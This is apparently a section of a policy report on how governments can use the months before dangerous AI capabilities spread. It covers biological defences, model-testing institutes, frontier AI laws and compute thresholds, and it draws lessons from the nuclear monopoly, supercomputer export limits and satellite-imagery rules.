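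Screening also doesn't cover every way of obtaining a pathogen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the new American policy, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who called screening necessary but only one of many tools. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

### Defences for after an outbreak begins

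The remaining defences are for cases where prevention has failed. In the table, the time for screening comes from the American policy, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Defence | Who must act | Time to build | Does a half-finished programme help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Legislators, suppliers | 2–3 years for one country's rules | Partly, since buyers can look for suppliers that don't screen |
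| Protective equipment | Governments, hospitals, manufacturers | Months to 2 years | Yes, each mask protects its wearer |
| Early detection | Health agencies, laboratories | 1–3 years | Yes, wherever it operates |
| Cleaner indoor air | Building owners, regulators | Years to decades | Yes, building by building |
| Broad-spectrum vaccines and drugs | Researchers, drug companies, regulators | A decade or more, with no guarantee | Very little before approval |

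Protective equipment is the quickest of these defences to obtain if governments order it before they need it. In early 2020 many hospitals ran short of masks because countries around the world were trying to buy them at once. Reusable respirators are well suited to stockpiling because a single respirator can protect a nurse or a power-station operator for months.

Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, a health agency that notices an outbreak two weeks sooner faces about one-eleventh as many cases (2^3.5 ≈ 11). Agencies can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers, which may reveal a disease before doctors recognise it. But this monitoring needs steady funding, even through years without an outbreak. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses the Covid-19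 pandemic to diagnose failures in American monitoring. It also treats preparation as a deterrent, since an attacker has less reason to try if the attack is likely to fail.

Cleaner air is the defence that needs the most people to act. A school can buy portable filters within weeks, but better ventilation in most public buildings depends on thousands of owners, who usually replace ventilation systems only when they renovate.

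Broad-spectrum treatments would help most against a pathogen nobody predicted. Toner suggested a universal flu vaccine, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and factories that could quickly switch to whatever treatment is needed. Researchers have pursued a universal flu vaccine for decades. AI may shorten the search for candidates, but however good the model is, trials will still take time to show that a product is safe.

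### Whether attackers keep the advantage

Better AI might help attackers more than defenders in biology, however well defenders use the time before frontier capabilities spread. An attacker chooses the pathogen and needs to succeed only once, while defenders may have to protect billions of people against a pathogen they have never seen. Anthropic also warned in its 2025 essay that a virus can spread far beyond its first target. Deaths from a biological attack cannot be reversed, whereas a hacked company can restore its computers from backups.

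This objection is strongest against defences designed for one pathogen, such as an ordinary vaccine. Masks, clean air and early detection don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, and they don't have to be perfect. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak shrinks when defences prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. Two independent measures that each prevent 45% would be enough, because together they let through 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, so each infected person would infect about 0.9 others. Attackers also face difficulties, as most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed at the laboratory work even with AI, and a contagious weapon can kill the people who release it.

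The reply is only partly convincing, because it depends on people using these defences. Many refused masks or vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic, and a more contagious virus would need stronger measures. Defenders can probably make a catastrophe much less likely and less deadly, but they cannot expect the near-complete protection that a patch gives against a single software flaw.

Delay is worth more when defences take longer to build. Once a company has installed a patch, it gains almost nothing from keeping the exploit secret for another month. Biological defences take years, so almost every month of delay means fewer people have a dangerous capability while defences are still weak. Suppose the defences take five years and the capability spreads after six months, leaving four and a half years of exposure. Another six months of delay would remove a ninth of that exposure. If the chance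 of a catastrophic attack were 1% for each year of exposure, the delay would reduce the risk by about half a percentage point, which matters a great deal when millions of lives are at stake.

A delay of a few months is therefore worth more in biology than in computer security, even though defenders can complete a smaller share of their work in that time. IFP likewise favours keeping the most dangerous capabilities from bad actors for longer while defences improve. If attackers keep the advantage even after defenders finish building, delay only postpones the danger, and the case for lasting limits on dangerous models and materials becomes stronger. Delay can also slow vaccine development, because the tools that might help an attacker also help researchers. The case for withholding is strongest for a small number of capabilities that have little ordinary use and have not yet been released.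 It is probably already too late to withdraw the general abilities that worried Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

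## Laws and public institutions set up while developers are few

Government institutions take a long time to build. While only a few developers have a capability, a government can learn what their models do, train staff to test them, set up channels for reporting accidents and obtain legal powers over developers. Britain and the United States gained knowledge and trained staff largely through voluntary agreements with companies. Mandatory reporting and new legal powers need legislation, which takes much longer.

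### Testing models before release

The Biden administration founded CAISI under another name in 2023. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration renegotiated those agreements, and in May 2026 CAISI signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

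By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testing these gives officials an early look at what anyone will be able to do with an equivalent open-weight model a few months later.

When Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, Britain's AISI could compare it with years of earlier test results. A government that began hiring testers that month would have spent much of the 20-week public window recruiting them.

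Both institutes need a company's consent to test a model that is not yet public. They can test an open-weight model after its release without permission, and can reuse the tests and comparison scores from their work on closed models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Trained testers are therefore one of the clearer examples of an early investment that keeps its value after a capability spreads, although they can only warn, as with Kimi K3.

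Officials also have to notice the warnings. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a well-known programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. Leading models scored around 80% in early 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. These scores are weaker evidence about hacking, where Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Still, a government that had followed them would have expected a substantial advance.

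Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He advised Congress to strengthen existing channels, such as the companies' agreements with CAISI and the Forum's arrangement for sharing threat information, because new institutions take longer to set up. This is sensible in the short term, but all six members are American, and they don't include the companies that published the most capable open-weight models of 2026. Members can also choose what to report through a voluntary channel.

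### The developers each law covers

Four laws require some developers to report on their models. All four target the few most advanced developers, usually through a *compute threshold*, the amount of training computation above which a law applies. Some also set a revenue threshold.

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | August 2025 |
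| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same group as in California | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

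California's law has two tiers. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any developer above the computation line must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers below the revenue line must publish these facts too. Only the larger companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they judge and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries could give officials some notice of a capability before its public release.

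California's legislature wrote that it wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In Toner's terms, the law has a frontier target. The legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

One provision should remain useful after a capability spreads. It lets developers exclude the risk from information that the public can already get, but only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model. So a company can't dismiss a danger because someone has published an open-weight model that gives out the same information.

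The incident rules have a large gap because their provision on stolen model weights requires a developer to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. A theft could end the window overnight, yet the state might not learn of it until someone had used the stolen model to hurt people, when it would be too late to warn defenders.

New York's law originally went further than California's. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a version that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. It applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computation for frontier models, whatever their revenue. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, is closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state replaced the spending threshold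 with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The final definition of a frontier model, reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, also follows California's and starts at 10^26 operations.

The change matters because distillation can produce a capable model with less computation. California counts the computation used in a model's original training and in any later training of that model, but it has no explicit rule for a model trained on a different model's answers.

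Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's July 2026 note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An earlier draft of California's law would also have required audits, but only from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the young AI auditing industry needed time to grow. The final law only requires large companies to describe how they use outside assessors.

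### The White House framework

The federal government acted faster than the states, though with less legal force. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary system for reviewing new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to qualify. Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

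The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the findings and decide which flaws to patch first. If it works, it could reduce the duplicated reports that burdened maintainers during Project Glasswing, and it would be useful whichever companies had the best models.

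Officials showed the review framework to companies on 4 August. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither condition clearly, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Companies would limit their own employees' access to a model under review and keep detailed records of who used it. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which the framework did not cover.

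Including open models in the framework would have made little difference in that case. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting the American government's favour, which means nothing to China. Including open models would still matter for American developers who publish their weights. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering it.

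China has its own rules. But according to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford University has noted that they deal more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

The American system may be less voluntary than it sounds. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on the August meeting. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 fit her view. Officials approved GPT-5.6's first users one by one.

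These episodes support the premise that a government can influence developers while they are few, but they also show how arbitrary that influence can be without public rules. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the government would not publish the framework, its thresholds or its list of trusted partners. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a de facto licensing system. A small developer can't prepare for a rule it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat rival companies equally.

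### How fixed lines go out of date

Compute thresholds are popular because developers can estimate the computation before training starts, and because it is a rough guide to what a model will be able to do. But better training methods keep reducing the computation that a given capability needs. Suppose it first needs *K* operations, the law's line is at *L*, and the need falls by a factor *a* every year. The capability drops below the line after

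t = ln(K/L) / ln(a)

years. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) reports that better methods double the value of a given amount of computation about every eight months, which is close to threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that first needs 10^26 operations drops below the EU's line of 10^25 after ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1 years. If the need falls sixfold a year, it takes about 15 months.

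Both periods are longer than the measured lag of 4 to 7 months. A capability that first needs 5 × 10^26 operations would, seven months later, need about 2.6 × 10^26 at the threefold rate or 1.8 × 10^26 at the sixfold rate. A follower training its own model would therefore still exceed California's threshold. On these averages, a compute threshold usually lasts long enough to cover the first followers.

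Some followers do much better than average. DeepSeek's V3 had 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the standard approximation of six operations per active weight per token, its main training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Researchers estimate that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25, more than ten times as many. V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o and nearly matched it on SemiAnalysis's scale. If the EU's duties had already applied, its threshold would have covered GPT-4o but not V3. The figure for GPT-4o is an outside estimate, and test scores may overstate V3's ability, but the difference is large enough to matter.

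More developers exceed any fixed threshold of training computation as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed such thresholds. They assumed that the computation available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, that 30% to 40% of it would go to training publicly released models, and that this share would be split among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

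The table gives their central forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets for the two legal thresholds. The first three forecast columns are running totals, and the last counts only models released that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | Within a factor of ten of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 | 15 |
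| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 | 15 |

If the central forecast is right, 48 new models will cross the EU's threshold in 2028, about twice as many as in 2025. Regulators will need more staff, or they will have to examine each model less closely. The number of companies should grow more slowly, because one company can release several models. Some of the counted models also fall outside the laws, for example because nobody offers them in Europe.

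Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and the true numbers fell within their ranges every time, but the test is weak because data from those years had shaped the method. Their source also leaves out many lesser-known models, so the totals are more likely to be too low than too high. Neither problem casts much doubt on the upward trend.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run avoids the growing workload. As the last column shows, a rule for models within a factor of ten of the largest would cover about 15 new models each year. But models with older capabilities would eventually fall outside it. Frontier training runs have been growing by a factor of four to five a year, and at that rate a run as large as today's biggest would no longer be covered after about 18 months. A regulator concerned with both the frontier and a particular dangerous capability therefore needs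 two rules, and the second should depend on tests of what a model can do.

Revenue thresholds have a different problem, because revenue is a reasonable guide to what a company can afford but a poor guide to the danger of its models. The thresholds spare small firms the paperwork, and a large company that publishes its model's weights is still covered because the Californian law counts the revenue of affiliated companies. But a specialised company that gives its best model away may never earn $500 million a year, even if millions of people download the model. If the model were above the computation threshold, California would still require basic reports from the company, but not a safety framework.

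The MIT brief suggested that once cheaper models catch up, governments might have to regulate data, algorithms and research breakthroughs. Restrictions on research would affect far more people than today's reporting rules do, and they are among the escalating controls Kapoor and Narayanan warned about. Preparing hospitals and software companies for an attack would not require such controls.

### Legislation compared with the length of the window

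Every measure here except the White House framework took longer than the 20-week public window that followed the announcement of Mythos Preview. California's bill took effect almost a year after it was introduced, which is quick for legislation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect 18 months after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than four years before its duties for general-purpose models began.

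Congress is further behind. After the June order, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called on Congress to make the protections mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). In September, the government instead relied on another voluntary arrangement, in which six companies promised independent audits and stronger internal controls, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

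Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
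- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If open-weight models keep trailing the frontier by 4 to 7 months, they could catch up with today's frontier and then with later ones, two to four times in all, before the law has much effect.

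A law usually takes effect too late to help with the capability that prompted it. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every January and spreads by the end of June, and Congress responds to the first one immediately with a law that takes 18 months to start. The law would start too late for the first two capabilities but in time for the third and every later one. If Congress had passed it a year earlier, it would have been ready for the second. Legislators therefore have good reason to begin before anyone knows exactly which danger will come next, provided that new dangerous capabilities keep appearing and a few developers keep reaching them first.

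When there are few developers, a government can meet with all of them at once. Legislation is still not easy, because the leading companies disagree about what they want and each can afford a large lobbying operation. In 高's account, OpenAI wanted federal law to replace the states' rules, while Anthropic favoured mandatory testing and opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong. Google proposed an industry-backed body under federal supervision. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed early restrictions on open-weight models.

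### Writing rules before the facts are in

Early laws risk locking in the wrong rules. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, describes the problem now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, society can easily change its course but can't foresee the harm. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is so widespread that changing course is slow and expensive.

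The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act contained no special rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers were still negotiating the Act when OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, so they could add a chapter on these models. If they had finished sooner, they would have had to amend a law already passed.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and the newer laws partly follow that advice. California's Department of Technology must recommend, by January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether to change who counts as a frontier developer. The European Commission can raise or lower the computation threshold for its stricter rules, and can apply those rules to individual models below the threshold. New York has created an office that can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

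These mechanisms differ in speed. California's officials can only recommend a change, and the legislature then has to pass it, which could take longer than two or three windows. The European and New York systems let regulators act without a new law, but this makes the rules less predictable, since a company may start training under one rule and finish under another. California told its officials to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. A threshold tied to the world's largest training run is hard to apply in advance and hard to verify, because companies often keep the size of their training runs secret.

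The content of a rule matters as much as how easy it is to revise. Lawmakers can require developers to report incidents or explain safety tests without predicting which capability will appear next, so a wrong guess about the technology does little damage. Requiring approval before release could do more to prevent a disaster, but officials who misjudge a model could keep a useful tool from defenders for months. The dilemma is therefore a stronger objection to the MONITOR Act than to SB 53.

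Flexibility can also weaken a law. New York reduced the RAISE Act's fines and removed its threshold for spending on computation before the law had applied to anyone. A regulator that can adjust a threshold will face similar pressure and needs its own evidence about models to judge whether a proposed change makes sense. Institutes such as AISI and CAISI can supply that evidence if governments keep funding them between emergencies.

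## What earlier temporary leads achieved: nuclear weapons, supercomputers and satellite images

The United States has tried at least three times to use a technological lead it knew would not last. For four years after 1945 it was the only country with nuclear weapons. In the 1980s it and Japan made almost all the world's fastest computers. In the late 1990s American law covered most satellites whose owners sold detailed images. Rivals caught up each time. The controls that lasted best were on the material for nuclear bombs, which is still hard to make.

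### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first nuclear bomb on 16 July 1945. On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control to a new United Nations commission. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he said another country might need "several years" to build a bomb from scratch. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, 38 months after the speech.

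Baruch's plan grew out of a report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had done most to shape, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. An international authority would own or manage every operation that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to the plants that produce bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as running research reactors, under licence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Baruch expected this to make inspection simple. If inspectors found a country running its own uranium enrichment plant, they would not have to work out what the plant was for, because having one would break the rules.

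The plan depended on a physical bottleneck. A scientific study described in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* had found that uranium and thorium were the only raw materials for nuclear fuel. Baruch therefore called tight control of raw materials a "keystone" of the plan. He also wanted the plan's international authority to do its own weapons research, because its inspectors could not detect misuse they did not understand. Governments have a similar reason to employ their own AI testers.

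The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first. Baruch also insisted that no country could use its United Nations veto to escape punishment, but the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. At the end of 1946 the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

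The American terms would have required the Soviet government to open its mines to foreigners and abandon its own bomb program while the United States kept a stockpile for an unstated number of years. A government that expected to catch up soon had little reason to accept. But better terms might have failed too. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the introduction to the Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

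The controls that lasted came after the monopoly ended. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, dates from 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970, more than twenty years after the Soviet test. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The other countries that joined the treaty promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In 1974 India tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main countries that exported nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter rules for sales.

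President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. One reason is that a bomb requires material that is hard to make, as well as a design. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosion, and a typical uranium weapon needs that share raised to about 90%. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor and then separated from the spent fuel in another plant. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to produce a copy. Libya bought a bomb design and enrichment equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but gave up its programme in 2003 before making any weapons material.

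The bottleneck is only part of the explanation. Germany and Japan could make the material but have chosen not to build weapons, partly because the United States promised to defend them. The controls also failed to stop Pakistan and North Korea from building them. The bottleneck has eased over time, because modern centrifuges enrich uranium with roughly a fiftieth of the electricity the older method needed, and centrifuge plants are easier to hide.

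### Speed limits for exported computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to communist countries. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their supercomputer exports, at first by keeping a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit on speed, measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Anyone exporting a faster machine needed special permission and safeguards.

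*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the American government, judged that the Cold War controls had worked well. Few communist countries were known to have secretly obtained and used Western supercomputers. But the study doubted the controls would keep working, because cheap mass-produced chips were rapidly getting faster.

The study's method was to look for a range in which a limit could do some good. Let *A* be the speed of the fastest computer that anyone can get regardless of the law, *N* the lowest speed that a feared military use requires, and *L* the legal limit. The limit is useful only if

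A ≤ L < N

A limit below *A* covers machines that officials cannot keep track of, and a limit at or above *N* lets companies freely export machines fast enough for the feared use.

To estimate *A*, Goodman and colleagues considered each computer's size, how many units its maker had sold, how many dealers sold it, and how easily buyers could upgrade it. They assumed that a popular model was beyond control two years after its launch. To estimate *N*, they asked the people who did the military work how powerful a computer they needed at minimum.

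In mid-1995, the study put *A* at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of feared uses, including the development of acoustic sensors, required at least about 7,000. Another, including weather forecasts for military operations, required at least about 10,000. The legal limit was 1,500, so it restricted many machines that foreign buyers could get anyway. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would have made sense, but not for long, because the study expected *A* to reach about 7,600 in 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

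Many uses already needed too little computing power for any export limit to prevent them. Engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, on a computer rated at only 958 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The computing power a given task needs (*N*) also tends to fall, because better software gets the same result from a slower machine. But new uses can require faster machines, so the range in which a limit can work may reopen at a higher level.

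The table shows how the limits changed. The limits from 1996 onward applied to countries such as China and Russia, and the earlier ones are the general definition of a supercomputer. The last column gives the best available estimate of *A*.

| Date of decision | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Speed available despite the limits (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 | No estimate |
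| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 4,000–5,000 by mid-1995 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 4,800, rising to 7,600 in 1997 (forecast) |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 | About 70,000, from linked computers |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | About 70,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | About 70,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | At least 70,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | At least 70,000 |

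If the forecast was right, the range closed in 1997 for the uses that began at 7,000 MTOPS. By May 1999 it had also closed for those that began at 10,000, at least where a *cluster*, a group of linked ordinary computers, could do the work. That month, a committee advising the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from commercially available parts. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, concluded in *Export Controls* (2000) that limits on individual machines were therefore ineffective.

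A follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), found the export limits still workable, though much weaker than before. It was getting hard to name an extremely important use that a hostile country would really pursue and that still needed a computer the government could control.

Officials kept raising the speed above which export controls applied as faster computers reached the market. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (February 2000) conceded that no definite line separated militarily useful speeds from harmless ones, and set a new level because computers that fast were widely available. In Toner's terms, the policy began with a fixed-capability target, based on particular feared uses, but came to cover whatever computers were fastest at the time.

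The procedure was too slow even for that. A law passed in November 1997 required companies to notify the government before exporting computers above a speed threshold to certain countries, and required the president to give Congress six months' notice before raising that threshold. An increase that President Clinton announced in July 1999 took effect on 23 January 2000, nine days before he announced the next one.

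In January 2001 his administration gave up on the approach. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) stated that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware" that could deal with clusters and faster chips. The administration would have preferred to remove most of the limits, but the law still required some, and the decision was left to the next president. The Bush administration raised the limit again in 2002. It later set a notification level in a new unit, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006).

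GAO thought that officials had sometimes been too quick to call computers uncontrollable. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford study had little hard evidence for its estimate of *A*. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, and the few foreign makers faced similar export rules. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) was more critical. The Bush administration had justified the limit of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten companies would soon be selling servers that fast, but GAO contacted all ten and found only one that made such a server.

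Clusters were also an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match a single fast machine. Some military uses need a computer small enough to fit in a ship or aircraft. The government therefore probably gave up the last of its advantage sooner than the technology required, at least for those uses.

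Two kinds of control did not depend on a computer's speed and outlasted the dispute. The 2001 announcement kept strict controls on specialised software, such as programs for designing weapons, and the government could still block the export of any computer, however slow, to a foreign weapons project. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary had pleaded guilty over 17 computers sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and was fined $8.5 million. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Russia agreed after two years of negotiations to move the computers to a civilian centre.

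### Satellite images of Israel

In 1996 Congress tied another restriction to what foreign competitors were selling. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment allows the government to license American satellite images of Israel only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than images available from commercial sources, which officials take to mean foreign ones. Michigan Public (2023) quotes an analyst who points out that the United States does not protect its own territory this way.

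From 1998 the limit was 2 metres, meaning that each dot in an image had to cover ground at least 2 metres across. At that resolution a car takes up about two dots. In *Kyl-Bingaman Update*, Brothers (2020) told a government advisory committee on 25 June 2020 that the limit had worked while most of the relevant satellites were under American jurisdiction. By then 12 companies in eight other countries operated satellites that could take sharper pictures and sold the images. More than 20 further satellites or groups of satellites were on the way.

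Brothers described how officials checked which images a customer could buy in practice. They contacted 16 satellite operators and resellers. Five sold images of Israel sharper than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. The officials also collected 12 sample images and had the resolution of each measured twice, independently. The sharpest had a resolution of 0.4 metres. Resellers in the United States could already sell such images, because the law covered only companies that held a satellite licence.

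The Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (21 July 2020) changed the limit to 0.4 metres. At that resolution the same car takes up about 50 dots. The department kept a limit because very few foreign companies were taking sharper images or would soon do so. American companies were still under the restriction when Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, according to Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue*.

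An Israeli defence official objected that terrorist groups could use the sharper images to locate military and civilian sites, as Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020) reported. The old limit had also hampered archaeologists who study the region from satellite images, and *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* (Fradley, 2020) described their years of campaigning against it. Lifting the limit probably added little danger, because anyone planning an attack could already have bought a foreign image.

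The law considers only the lower end of the range that Goodman and colleagues described. Officials consider how much detail is already for sale, not how much an attacker needs. This spares them a hard judgement about danger, and in principle it stops American companies from losing sales without any benefit to security. In practice the limit probably lagged behind the market. Officials reviewed it in 2018 and left it at 2 metres, although the French Pléiades satellites had been providing commercial images at about half a metre since 2012. A foreign image counted only if buyers could get it "readily and consistently", and meeting that test can take years.

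### What carries over to AI

A finished AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb or a supercomputer. Libya had a bomb design and was still far from having a bomb, while anyone with a model's weights has the whole capability and needs only enough chips to run it. Three chips can be enough for GLM-5.3. Satellite images are also easy to copy, at almost no cost, but they go out of date, whereas a model can find flaws in software written after its training ended.

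Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to weapons material, because few companies can make them. But the comparison is weak for a fixed capability, because the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls severalfold a year, while a simple bomb needs roughly as much enriched uranium as it did decades ago. Chip controls meant to keep a particular capability from spreading are therefore likely to lose their effect, as the supercomputer limits did. As Toner argued, chip controls have a better chance of slowing a rival at the frontier.

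In these cases, whether the rivals wanted the same thing mattered more than how many there were. In 1946 the United States needed the agreement of one other government and did not get it. In 1984 it again needed one, and Japan, an ally, agreed. In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies, but they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty together because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. An agreement between American and Chinese developers to withhold dangerous weights would need a similar common interest, such as protecting hospitals and banks in both countries from criminals with a capable model. But a developer that attracts users by publishing its weights would give up more than one that sells access, so the agreement might have to include compensation.

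Speed is the most discouraging difference. Baruch presented his plan 11 months after the first nuclear test, when the US nuclear monopoly still had more than three years left. An AI plan that took 11 months to prepare after the announcement of Mythos Preview would have come about six months after the public window for the model's exploit-writing skill closed.

AI rules also need more frequent revision than the computer export limits did. Goodman and colleagues recommended reviewing those limits at least once a year. The White House calculated in 2000 that ordinary chips had become eight times faster since the 1996 limits took effect, or about 1.7 times faster each year. If the computation needed for a given AI capability falls threefold to sixfold a year, a compute threshold for that capability becomes as outdated in three and a half to six months as the export limits did in a year.

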